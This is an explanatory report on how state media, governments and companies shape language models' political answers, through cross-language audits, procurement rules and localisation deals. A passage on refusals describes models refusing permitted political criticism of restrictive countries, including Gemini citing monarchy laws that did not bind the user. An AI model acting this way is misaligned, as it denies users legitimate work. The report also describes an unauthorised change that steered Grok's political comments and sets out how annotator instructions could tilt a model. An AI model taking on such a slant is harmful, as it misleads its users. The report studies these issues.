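If Chinese state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original languages. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

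A repeat of the comparison covered more models and used a model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 3 and 88.2% for Claude Opus 3, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company.

Questions from real users showed the same pattern. The researchers took 822 questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more such questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They counted only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations as opening with a request about Chinese politics. Roughly half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so other people may read the answers too.

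These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese text that no official scripted or selected may also be more favorable to China, because its writers are patriotic or cautious. The Llama experiment makes state media a more likely cause, because scripted news shifted the answers more than other Chinese text did.

Direct government control still has a much stronger effect. DeepSeek-R1, which is subject to Chinese regulation, gave an answer more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions.

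### The survey of 37 countries

The last study looks for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Finland. This rule makes it easier to connect text in a language with one country's press, but it leaves out Arabic, whose speakers live in many countries with controlled media.

The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the national-language answers tended to be more favourable to those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The six countries in the index's lowest category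 include India, so a country that holds elections can still have this problem.

This is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and perhaps in how popular their governments are. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. The pattern generally disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, and it also appeared with five other measures of media freedom.

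| Study | Models | When the researchers ran it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| State wording in CulturaX | None | March to April 2024 | A description of one public collection |
| Phrase completion | GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3, Claude Opus 3 | January 2025 | An inference about what the models read |
| Further training | Llama 2 13B | March 2024 to January 2025 | A causal claim about this model |
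| Chinese and English questions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3, Claude Opus 3 | November 2023 to May 2024 | A causal claim about language, but not about state media |
| Real users' questions | The same four | September 2024 for WildChat | The same |
| 37 countries | The same four | January to February 2025 | A correlation |

The researchers argue that state control of the media best explains all six results, though they admit that no single result is decisive. The case is strongest for China, where they have the text, the memorised phrases and the experiment. For the other 37 countries, they have only the correlation. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they explain that they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence foreign models.

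### Results on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the commercial models it studied. The researchers therefore repeated several studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

The *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and all nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, with the Chinese answer more favourable 59% of the time, but only because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Comparing languages can therefore miss a model that favours a government in all of them.

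*Cross-National Audit* reports that the survey of 37 countries also gave the same overall result. In both repeats, unlike in the paper, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the country survey and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the exact figures can't be compared between models or with the older results.

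*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models also completed more of the state phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer answers, which gave a matching phrase more room to appear. The repeated tests confirm that the pattern persists in newer models, but they add no evidence about its cause, because nobody outside the companies can change these models' training data.

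The refusals that the researchers set aside can also reflect a government's influence. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board, working from Australia, asked ten models to write political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai and Cambodian kings, it usually cited laws against insulting the monarch, which did not bind a user in Australia. Developers can avoid this, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

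### What a builder may import without meaning to

A developer who gathers ordinary web pages in the language of a country with a controlled press may pick up the government's views without any warning, whereas WanJuan's builders state that they designed it to fit official values.

Waight and colleagues studied the first stage of training, so extending their findings to preference and evaluation data is an inference. State-controlled media could influence this data in at least three ways. A model trained on state wording may write the candidate answers, leaving annotators to choose between two versions of the official line. A test-writer may take questions and reference answers from local news sites, so an accurate but critical answer loses marks. And annotators who have read the same press all their lives may sincerely prefer its account. A community-built dataset could then favour the government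 even if no official helped build it.

The danger is probably greatest for small languages. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and used mostly in one country. A state broadcaster in a country with a low-resource language could easily fit that description. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to stop AI companies from using their articles.

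Later training may reduce the effect. When the researchers translated the Llama models' instructions into Chinese, the influence of the scripted news weakened but did not disappear. That gives some reason to think good local-language preference data could correct a slant from the web. But commercial models go through extensive post-training, and their answers still differ between languages.

A builder can check for the problem by asking the same political questions in the local language and in several others, then having people with different political views read the answers. A difference between languages is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the local-language answer is wrong. The studies measured how favourable answers were, not how accurate, and English text has its own slants. A company could remove the difference by translating every question into English before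 answering, but this would not solve the problem because the state's text would still be in the training data.

### Steering by an elected government and by a company

The United States government has used its buying power to influence how models answer. President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

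The order names only one example of ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It gives no example from the political right. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a clear reason to remove one kind of slant but much less guidance about any other.

The order is far narrower than China's rules because it applies to what the government buys, not to what the public may use. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the government's guidance bans no particular model. The guidance also exempts national security systems that the Department of Defense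 manages. Still, a company that prefers to maintain one model might apply the federal terms to all its customers.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing rules. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies must also let employees report AI answers that violate the principles. Those reports could become evaluation data, judged by federal employees against a presidential order.

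Agencies were still carrying out the order in autumn 2026. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the principles in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On 1 October, after taking up some of the public comments, the agency issued a policy for immediate use (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance supporting the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

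The neutrality principle covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally. It would not cover a foreign government's position that a model learned from the web, although the truth-seeking principle might apply if the model's answer were false.

Companies can steer their own models more directly. Waight and colleagues note that in May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic. The topic was South Africa's racial politics, and Grok had commented on "white genocide" there. The episode shows that someone with access to a company's software can redirect a chatbot without collecting any preference data. It is not evidence that Musk ordered the change, which xAI called unauthorised. Grok's comments were conspicuous and made the news within days, but a user who asks about politics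 in only one language cannot easily tell that the answer would differ in another.

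## Iceland, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates: governments adapting OpenAI's models

Iceland, with about 400,000 people, is too small to put pressure on American AI companies through what it buys, as the United States can, so it tried persuasion. It paid for language data, gave the data away and offered OpenAI help in using it. Estonia has since worked with OpenAI to adapt ChatGPT for its schools, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has negotiated a version for its government. All three rely on a foreign company for the model itself, so what they can build depends partly on what that company allows.

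### Public money and open licences in Iceland

Icelandic children encounter a lot of English in games and online, and many Icelanders fear for Icelandic. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), a playbook that Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote for other small language communities, dates the effort to 2014, when parliament unanimously passed a resolution on Icelandic in the digital age. A government programme for language technology ran from 2019 to 2023. Universities, public institutions and companies shared the core work, and the state paid its full cost. The state also refunded half the eligible costs of companies that built Icelandic into their products. The home market was too small for companies to pay for such work out of sales.

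The programme produced a large collection of Icelandic text, translated texts for training translation software, and spelling and grammar checkers. Members of the public recorded thousands of hours of speech through a website whose patron was the president.

The government released all of this under open licences, which let anyone use the material for free, including in commercial products. It wanted to get Icelandic into as much software as possible. But this means Iceland cannot charge companies that profit from the data or choose which companies use it. Some Māori and African projects use restrictive licences for that reason.

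Novels were harder to obtain because authors feared lost sales and machine imitations of their style. Under the programme's compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland, contributed manuscripts are cut into fragments of about 500 words, which go into the collection in random order. The training data also omits authors' names by default. An 80,000-word novel would become about 160 fragments, so a model could learn its vocabulary and grammar but could not reproduce the book. It could still pick up the author's style, but could not connect that style with a name. The drawback for training is that a model learns little from such short fragments about how a long story holds together.

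### Forty volunteers and GPT-4

In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies. The most successful meeting resulted in a partnership between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, assembled 40 volunteers to teach Icelandic to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the procedure. A volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt, and the model wrote four candidate answers. The volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4 further.

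Editing answers can teach a model something new, which is hard to do with comparisons. If all four answers contained the same grammatical mistake, the corrected version would still show the model the right form. But editing takes more skill and time than choosing, which limits how many examples 40 unpaid people can produce.

In one published example, GPT-4 was asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in prams. It answered yes and gave sensible reasons, but got several word endings wrong. The corrected version fixes the grammar and spelling but changes none of the claims. One example can't represent the whole dataset, and OpenAI says the volunteers also taught cultural knowledge. Still, almost any literate Icelander would make the same corrections, so it matters little who the 40 volunteers were, though it would matter a lot if they had been choosing between answers about whaling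 or immigration.

OpenAI also claims that this kind of training "produces results with just 100 examples", which would make it feasible for almost any language community. It contrasts this with an earlier attempt by Þorsteinsson's team to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, which had disappointing results. But the newer effort used GPT-4, which already wrote much better Icelandic than GPT-3, so the comparison does not show that the new method needs less data. OpenAI gives no test result for training on 100 examples.

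After the volunteers' work, the collaboration continued, and by September 2024 Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of text available to OpenAI, along with tests of Icelandic. According to the ministry, OpenAI used the text to improve GPT-4 Turbo and used it again in all later models.

### What Miðeind measured

Miðeind built the tests and ran them on successive GPT models. The ministry reports that the tests "confirmed gradual improvement with each update", but the playbook contains no scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. Miðeind also had a stake in the result because it planned to run its voice assistant, Embla, on GPT-4. But it published a leaderboard comparing models on Icelandic, which lets outsiders check its claims.

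The newest model in the playbook is GPT-4o, from 2024. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since then and probably write better Icelandic too, but neither the playbook nor OpenAI's account can show how far current models' Icelandic still falls short of their English.

Nothing published isolates the effect of the 40 volunteers. OpenAI did not release scores for the same version of GPT-4 before and after the volunteers' work, and wrote only that the model had "some room for improvement" after one round. Later models were trained on the Icelandic text and were stronger in general. GPT-4o also had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary of word fragments, after Miðeind had pointed out problems with rare letters and with how the models split Icelandic words. To separate the volunteers' effect from these changes, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, only one of them on the volunteers'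 answers, and have Icelanders grade both without knowing which was which.

That result would help other countries. A government with a small budget cannot tell from Iceland's experience whether to pay for annotators or for text. OpenAI's repeated use of the text suggests it found the text valuable, which is weak evidence for paying for text.

Iceland's project also reveals little about values. The ministry acknowledges that work on multilingual models has focused on correct language, and that history, culture and bias need more attention. In one example it gives, models more often chose the feminine form of some Icelandic adjectives describing bad character. The ministry was preparing a campaign to let the public help decide what counts as toxic or biased speech, because it believes technology companies should not decide this alone.

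Kazakhstan is following a similar path. *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the Qazaq Tili association and OpenAI have built a set of tests written in Kazakh from the start. The tests cover grammar, proverbs, translation, children's literature and safety, and a separate set of 500 questions covers history, traditions and culture. Speakers usually agree on the answer to a grammar question but may disagree about twentieth-century history, where whoever writes the answer key will decide which account counts as correct.

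### The Estonian school app

Estonia wanted to change how ChatGPT teaches as well as the language it uses. Its AI Leap programme began in 2025 and gives students in the tenth and eleventh grades an app that runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu. Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the budget for the pilot year at €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. Schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until the law changed in December 2025, and students got access in late January 2026.

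If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. The developers test the app against these criteria and adjust it where it falls short. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, says in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a local team refines the app's system instructions, so at least some of the adaptation needs no new training.

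Visak also wants safety advice to fit the country, so that a student in danger hears about the emergency number 112 and Estonian youth services, not the American 911. Estonian law treats students' chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without consent. The programme also does not allow OpenAI to train its models on the chats.

Students have been less enthusiastic than the designers hoped. TI-Hüpe (2026), a set of slides the programme published under its Estonian name, reports that 19,674 students had been invited by May 2026. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29% of those invited) used the app that month. That same month, OpenAI wrote in *The next phase of OpenAI’s Education for Countries* (2026) that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, which is closer to the number invited than to the number using it.

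In a spring survey, students rated their satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Only about 20% were keen to recommend the app, and nearly half were unlikely to. The survey had 182 respondents, too few to be strong evidence about all the students, but their complaints are informative. They said that the app asks too many questions, that its defaulting to Estonian is confusing when they study foreign languages, and that ordinary ChatGPT is better.

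The first complaint is about something the psychologists designed on purpose. If OpenAI collected preference data from these students and trained the app on it, the app would probably go back to giving quick, finished answers. The students and psychologists share a culture and a language, yet they would produce different data. Estonia chose the psychologists' criteria, and that choice is only justified if the app helps students learn.

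No one knows yet whether Estonia's programme, TI-Hüpe, helps students learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, covering more than 9,000 students. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its education work with governments contains no measured learning results, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. Meanwhile, Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme is expanding to vocational schools, and TI-Hüpe plans for 38,000 students in those schools and the new tenth grades.

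AI Leap commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics and lists the 12 risks the centre identified. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign provider passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the app may lack grounding in the Estonian curriculum and culture. A domestic replacement could reduce Estonia's dependence on OpenAI, but the centre warned that it might be lower in quality and less secure.

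### What OpenAI lets a government change

In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) offered governments a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, adapted to their language and culture. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as including "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it then announced the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, as the programme's first partner.

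OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the limits on customisation. These limits draw on the company's Model Spec, a public document on how it intends its models to behave.

| Change | OpenAI's rule | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Language or tone | Allowed | The school app replies in Estonian |
| Omitting content for legal reasons | Allowed if each affected answer states the type of content removed and why | A notice that local law restricts an answer about gay rights |
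| Adding information | Allowed if the answer identifies it | A marked statement of the government's position |
| Changing the substance or balance of facts | Not allowed | An account of a monarchy that mentions only its achievements |

A notice that something has been omitted lets users know they might look elsewhere, even if it doesn't reveal what is missing. China's tests, by contrast, reward a smooth answer that harms no official interest, and readers may never suspect that anything was left out.

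The line between tone and balance is harder to apply. Suppose someone asks whether a country should hold elections for its head of government. A polite answer that sets out both sides differs only in tone from a blunt one that does the same. If the polite answer spends four paragraphs on stability and one sentence on accountability, every statement in it may be true, but the balance has changed. OpenAI doesn't say how much imbalance breaks the rule, so someone has to decide.

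Even harmless localisation can conflict with OpenAI's rule. Iceland's ministry notes that a model asked in Icelandic who discovered America might name Leifur Eiríksson, while the English answer would probably be Christopher Columbus. Many Icelanders would welcome the difference as a sign that the model reflects their history. Read strictly, though, the rule would require the model to give the same facts in both languages and vary only the wording. The audits by Waight and colleagues also found GPT-5.5 more favourable to Chinese leaders in Chinese than in English, although no government had ordered a localised version. OpenAI intends its models to follow the rule, but its ordinary models do not yet fully do so.

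It is also unclear which deployments the rule covers. A few red lines apply to all of them, including bans on using models to help with persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic life. But OpenAI lists the rule on facts and the promise to disclose omissions among its commitments for products it provides directly to consumers. Those commitments might not cover a chatbot that a partner company runs for government officials. In the same text, however, OpenAI describes the Model Spec's rules as applying everywhere it deploys its models, so either interpretation is defensible.

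### The version for the Emirati government

That gap matters for the UAE. On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an AI group, on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

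One unnamed person reported that hope, describing what the government wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI said it would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adjusting it where Emirati law prohibits content and notifying users.

Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts models for local markets through post-training because retraining them from scratch would cost too much. Small changes can adjust a model's dialect by drawing on Arabic it was already trained on. The same should hold for politics if the training data included plenty of official Arabic text, as seems likely. Suppose the model gives a pro-government answer 10% of the time and annotators prefer that answer in 60% of comparisons. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for reward-model training described earlier would raise that answer's share to about 87%. A government that wrote the annotators' instructions could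 therefore change the model's usual answer without making those instructions extreme.

The partnership has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules, beginning with food imports. The models run on computers inside the UAE. Officials can trace each assessment to the relevant rule, and they make the final decision. Under another agreement, which runs for five years, G42's subsidiary Inception42 will help supply the models to public bodies, companies and schools across the UAE. According to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the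 partnership began early in the year.

These agreements confirm that the Emirati government is using OpenAI's models, but they do not establish whether OpenAI and G42 finished the version that Albergotti described or gave it a political slant. The plan to supply schools makes the answer more important because students, unlike most officials checking food imports, ask about history and government.

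### Whether the government speaks for its people

A government can argue that it has a better right than a foreign company to decide how a chatbot speaks to its citizens, because it makes the country's laws and runs its schools. This argument is fairly strong in Iceland and Estonia. Iceland's parliament voted for the language policy, and Estonia changed its law before students used the app. Voters in both countries can replace a government whose choices they dislike, and critics can campaign against those choices.

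An elected government can still fail to represent a minority on some questions. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and an app that replies in Estonian outside language lessons serves national policy better than it serves a student who thinks in Russian. The majority may have good reasons for that policy, such as giving every student a strong command of Estonian, but evidence that it suits Russian speakers would have to come from them.

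In the UAE, citizens cannot vote out their rulers, and most residents are foreigners with no vote at all. Many Emiratis may sincerely support the monarchy, but a chatbot that follows the government's political line would be evidence only of what the rulers want, since it would give the same answers if half the population privately disagreed. The government's claim to represent the culture is therefore weak on the questions where the rulers have the most to gain.

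The UAE still has two reasonable defences. The first, as in China, is that companies must obey local law, which OpenAI's rules allow for. But a ban on certain content only requires a chatbot to leave it out, which it can do openly, and does not require it to praise anyone.

The other defence is that the reported version is for the government's own use. Governments tell their staff how to present policy, and a tool that drafts press releases can reasonably present it favourably. This defence is weaker if officials also use the tool to check whether a policy is failing, because a favourable answer could mislead the government. It fails if the same model answers citizens who believe they are using ordinary ChatGPT.

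### Whether the company can protect users

OpenAI can argue, with some justification, that its rules protect people whose government will not. The rules are public, and at least in consumer products they forbid the kind of slant the UAE reportedly wanted. Emiratis will also still have the global ChatGPT for comparison. Citizens who cannot vote against their ruler may be better off with a company that refuses some of the ruler's requests than with one that accepts them all.

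But Emiratis and Estonians did not choose OpenAI's rules either. The company writes, interprets and can revise them, and a user who thinks a localised answer breaks them has no outside body to appeal to. Its ideas about balance may also reflect the assumptions of the Americans who run it. The Estonian centre's worry about value drift applies equally to a provider with good intentions.

OpenAI also has money at stake. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that the UAE might again be important as Altman sought another $50 billion. OpenAI would therefore risk losing an investor and a large customer if it enforced its limits strictly, though this does not show that it has bent its rules.

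A refusal by OpenAI might not stop the government. The UAE has tried for years to develop its own models that reflect its culture, and it could train an openly available model to follow its political line without anyone's permission. OpenAI can defend a compromise by arguing that the alternative would have no limits. But that argument could excuse almost any concession unless the company says in advance which requests it would refuse even if it lost the contract. The rule on the balance of facts would set such a limit if OpenAI stated clearly that it covers government versions.

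Outside testing would make both sides' claims easier to judge. In its November report, OpenAI advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. The advice concerns schools, but it would also suit political questions if the government couldn't veto the evaluation either. Estonia has part of such a system. The Estonian Language Institute has started testing models on Estonian language, culture and safety, although OpenAI is a partner in the trial of the school app. Researchers could adapt Waight and colleagues' comparison between languages to compare the Emirati version with the global ChatGPT. If only government staff can use the Emirati version, the researchers would first need permission from the government whose influence they wanted to measure.

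## Meta's Community Alignment dataset and the sameness of model answers

AI models can come to give similar answers without anyone intending it. Companies that never consult one another may train on similar text, and their models then give users in Rome and Delhi much the same advice. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who in 2021 studied organisations that share one scoring rule. The rule may look best to each organisation, but they then all make the same mistakes. If every employer screens applicants with the same program, an applicant it wrongly rejects gets no interviews.

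In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use "algorithmic monoculture" more broadly, to mean separate language models that give similar answers. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, compared models' answers with the choices of 15,000 people, then built a preference dataset called Community Alignment to address the sameness they found.

### What 15,000 people chose

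The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it by race. Participants saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60 everyday requests, such as which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece or how to get over stage fright. For each prompt, they picked one of four short answers in their own language. In India, half the participants read Hindi and half read English.

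Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, wrote all the answers. One was its default answer. For the others, the researchers asked it for differing perspectives and selected three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey:

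- Traditional versus secular-rational values: traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice, and are more accepting of social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values: survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality for women and gay people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

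The remaining prompts concerned individualism or gender roles. In an earlier, smaller study of about 200 people per country, participants could write the answers they would have liked. These answers differed most clearly along the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The averages looked much alike in all five countries, clustering around the balanced position with many people on either side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were not political. The survey questions behind the dimensions cover God, abortion and national pride, and countries differ far more on those topics than on gifts for a niece.

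That finding weakens the case for a separate model for each nation. On these prompts and dimensions, an Italian builder and a Brazilian one would collect similar average preferences, and both would have to decide what to do about citizens who disagree.

The scores leave out every time someone picked Llama's default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, while choosing at random would give 25%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given those values two of the four options. But the exclusion also hides how often people liked what the model wrote without special instructions. They may have liked its style rather than its values, and the survey cannot separate the two.

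It also leaves few scored choices per person. An American would have seen about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. Removing the defaults leaves about three on each. With so few, someone who picked at random among the other three answers would have an average other than exactly 0.5 about 74% of the time (20 cases out of 27), so some of the variation among people is probably chance. To show that the variation reflects settled values, researchers would have to check whether a person who picks the traditional answer on one prompt tends to do so on others.

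### How 21 models answered

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and let them answer freely. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one people had seen and decided which leaned further towards secular-rational or self-expression values. It compared every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 20 times per model.

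In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The 41% figure is the share of people whose average leaning falls within the models' range, not the share of answers that people would accept. It is also hard to interpret because each person's average is based on so few choices. With three scored choices per dimension, people choosing at random would average 0.5 or more on both dimensions about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, the figure does not show that the other 59% hold traditional or survival values. The result for the models is more reliable because each score averages answers to dozens of prompts and 21 models leaned the same way.

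That result depends on the judge's accuracy. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 88% to 91% for survival versus self-expression, depending on the language. A consistent bias in the judge could have produced the models' shared lean, but random mistakes at this rate could not, because they would pull the scores towards the middle. The judge may also have been less accurate on the models' answers, which were of their usual length, than on the check's two- or three-sentence answers, which were chosen to differ clearly.

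Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, with somewhat more variation, but in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, while in Hindi it wrote that Wikipedia is free, neutral and saves time. Waight and colleagues found that the language of a question changes political answers, and here it also changed the answer to a non-political request. The Hindi answers do not necessarily suit Hindi speakers better, since Indian participants were divided too.

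All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer generations. So the study is good evidence that those models lean the same way, but weaker evidence about models now in use.

### Why four similar answers make poor preference data

People who build preference datasets usually collect candidate answers by asking one model the same question several times or asking several models once each. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, high enough for the answers to differ. But answers with different wording can still express the same values, and Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values expressed.

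They measured coverage, the share of prompts for which a set of four candidate answers includes at least one with a given value. Averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If each draw has a chance p of producing a traditional answer, then:

P(at least one in n draws) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draw has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four draws is 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers (ln(0.4) / ln(0.96) ≈ 22.4). Few annotators would read 23 answers carefully before choosing one.

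Even 23 is a low estimate, because the calculation assumes the same chance for every prompt. Suppose a model often gives traditional advice about weddings but never about careers. More draws would add traditional answers about weddings but none about careers, so average coverage might never reach 60%.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator may pick the warmest, and the dataset records a preference for warmth. If 15% of 1,000 sets included a religious answer, the annotator could express the religious preference in about 150 and would have to choose on other grounds in the rest.

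Hiring more religious annotators or giving their votes more weight would not solve this. A government or language community that recruits its own annotators has the same problem if it takes the candidate answers from a commercial model.

### Asking one model for four different answers

The researchers address this sameness with negatively-correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They prompt one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", so that it writes all four together and can consider its earlier answers when writing the next.

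For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independently generated answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o generated four answers together, one offered to talk through the task, another suggested trying it for five minutes, and a third said that life is about more than productivity.

| Value | Coverage, four independent answers | Implied chance per draw | Coverage, four answers written together | Independent draws needed to match |
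|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 4% | 60% | 23 |
| Survival | 30% | 8.5% | 53% | 9 |

The instruction does not mention religion, security or any of the four values, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default. This makes the problem much easier to fix than if they had lacked the knowledge.

The method still leaves 40% of sets without a traditional answer, and coverage doesn't measure whether the traditional answers are good. A model may write what an outsider imagines a devout person wants to hear, and a devout annotator may reject it for that reason. It would then look from the data as if religious people prefer secular answers. A builder could reduce this risk by having members of the culture write or correct some of the candidates, as Iceland's volunteers did with GPT-4's grammar, but that costs far more than changing the prompt.

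### What the different answers did to training

To test whether more varied candidate answers help a model learn, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three sets of answers. The first was sampled independently from a single Llama model, and the second used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. For the third, they had one Llama model write four different answers together. The judge then simulated an annotator who always preferred the answer that best expressed one chosen value.

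They used the resulting data in four ways:

- Prompt steering shows the model ten of the chosen answers as examples, without any training.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the chosen answers.
- DPO also uses the rejected answers.
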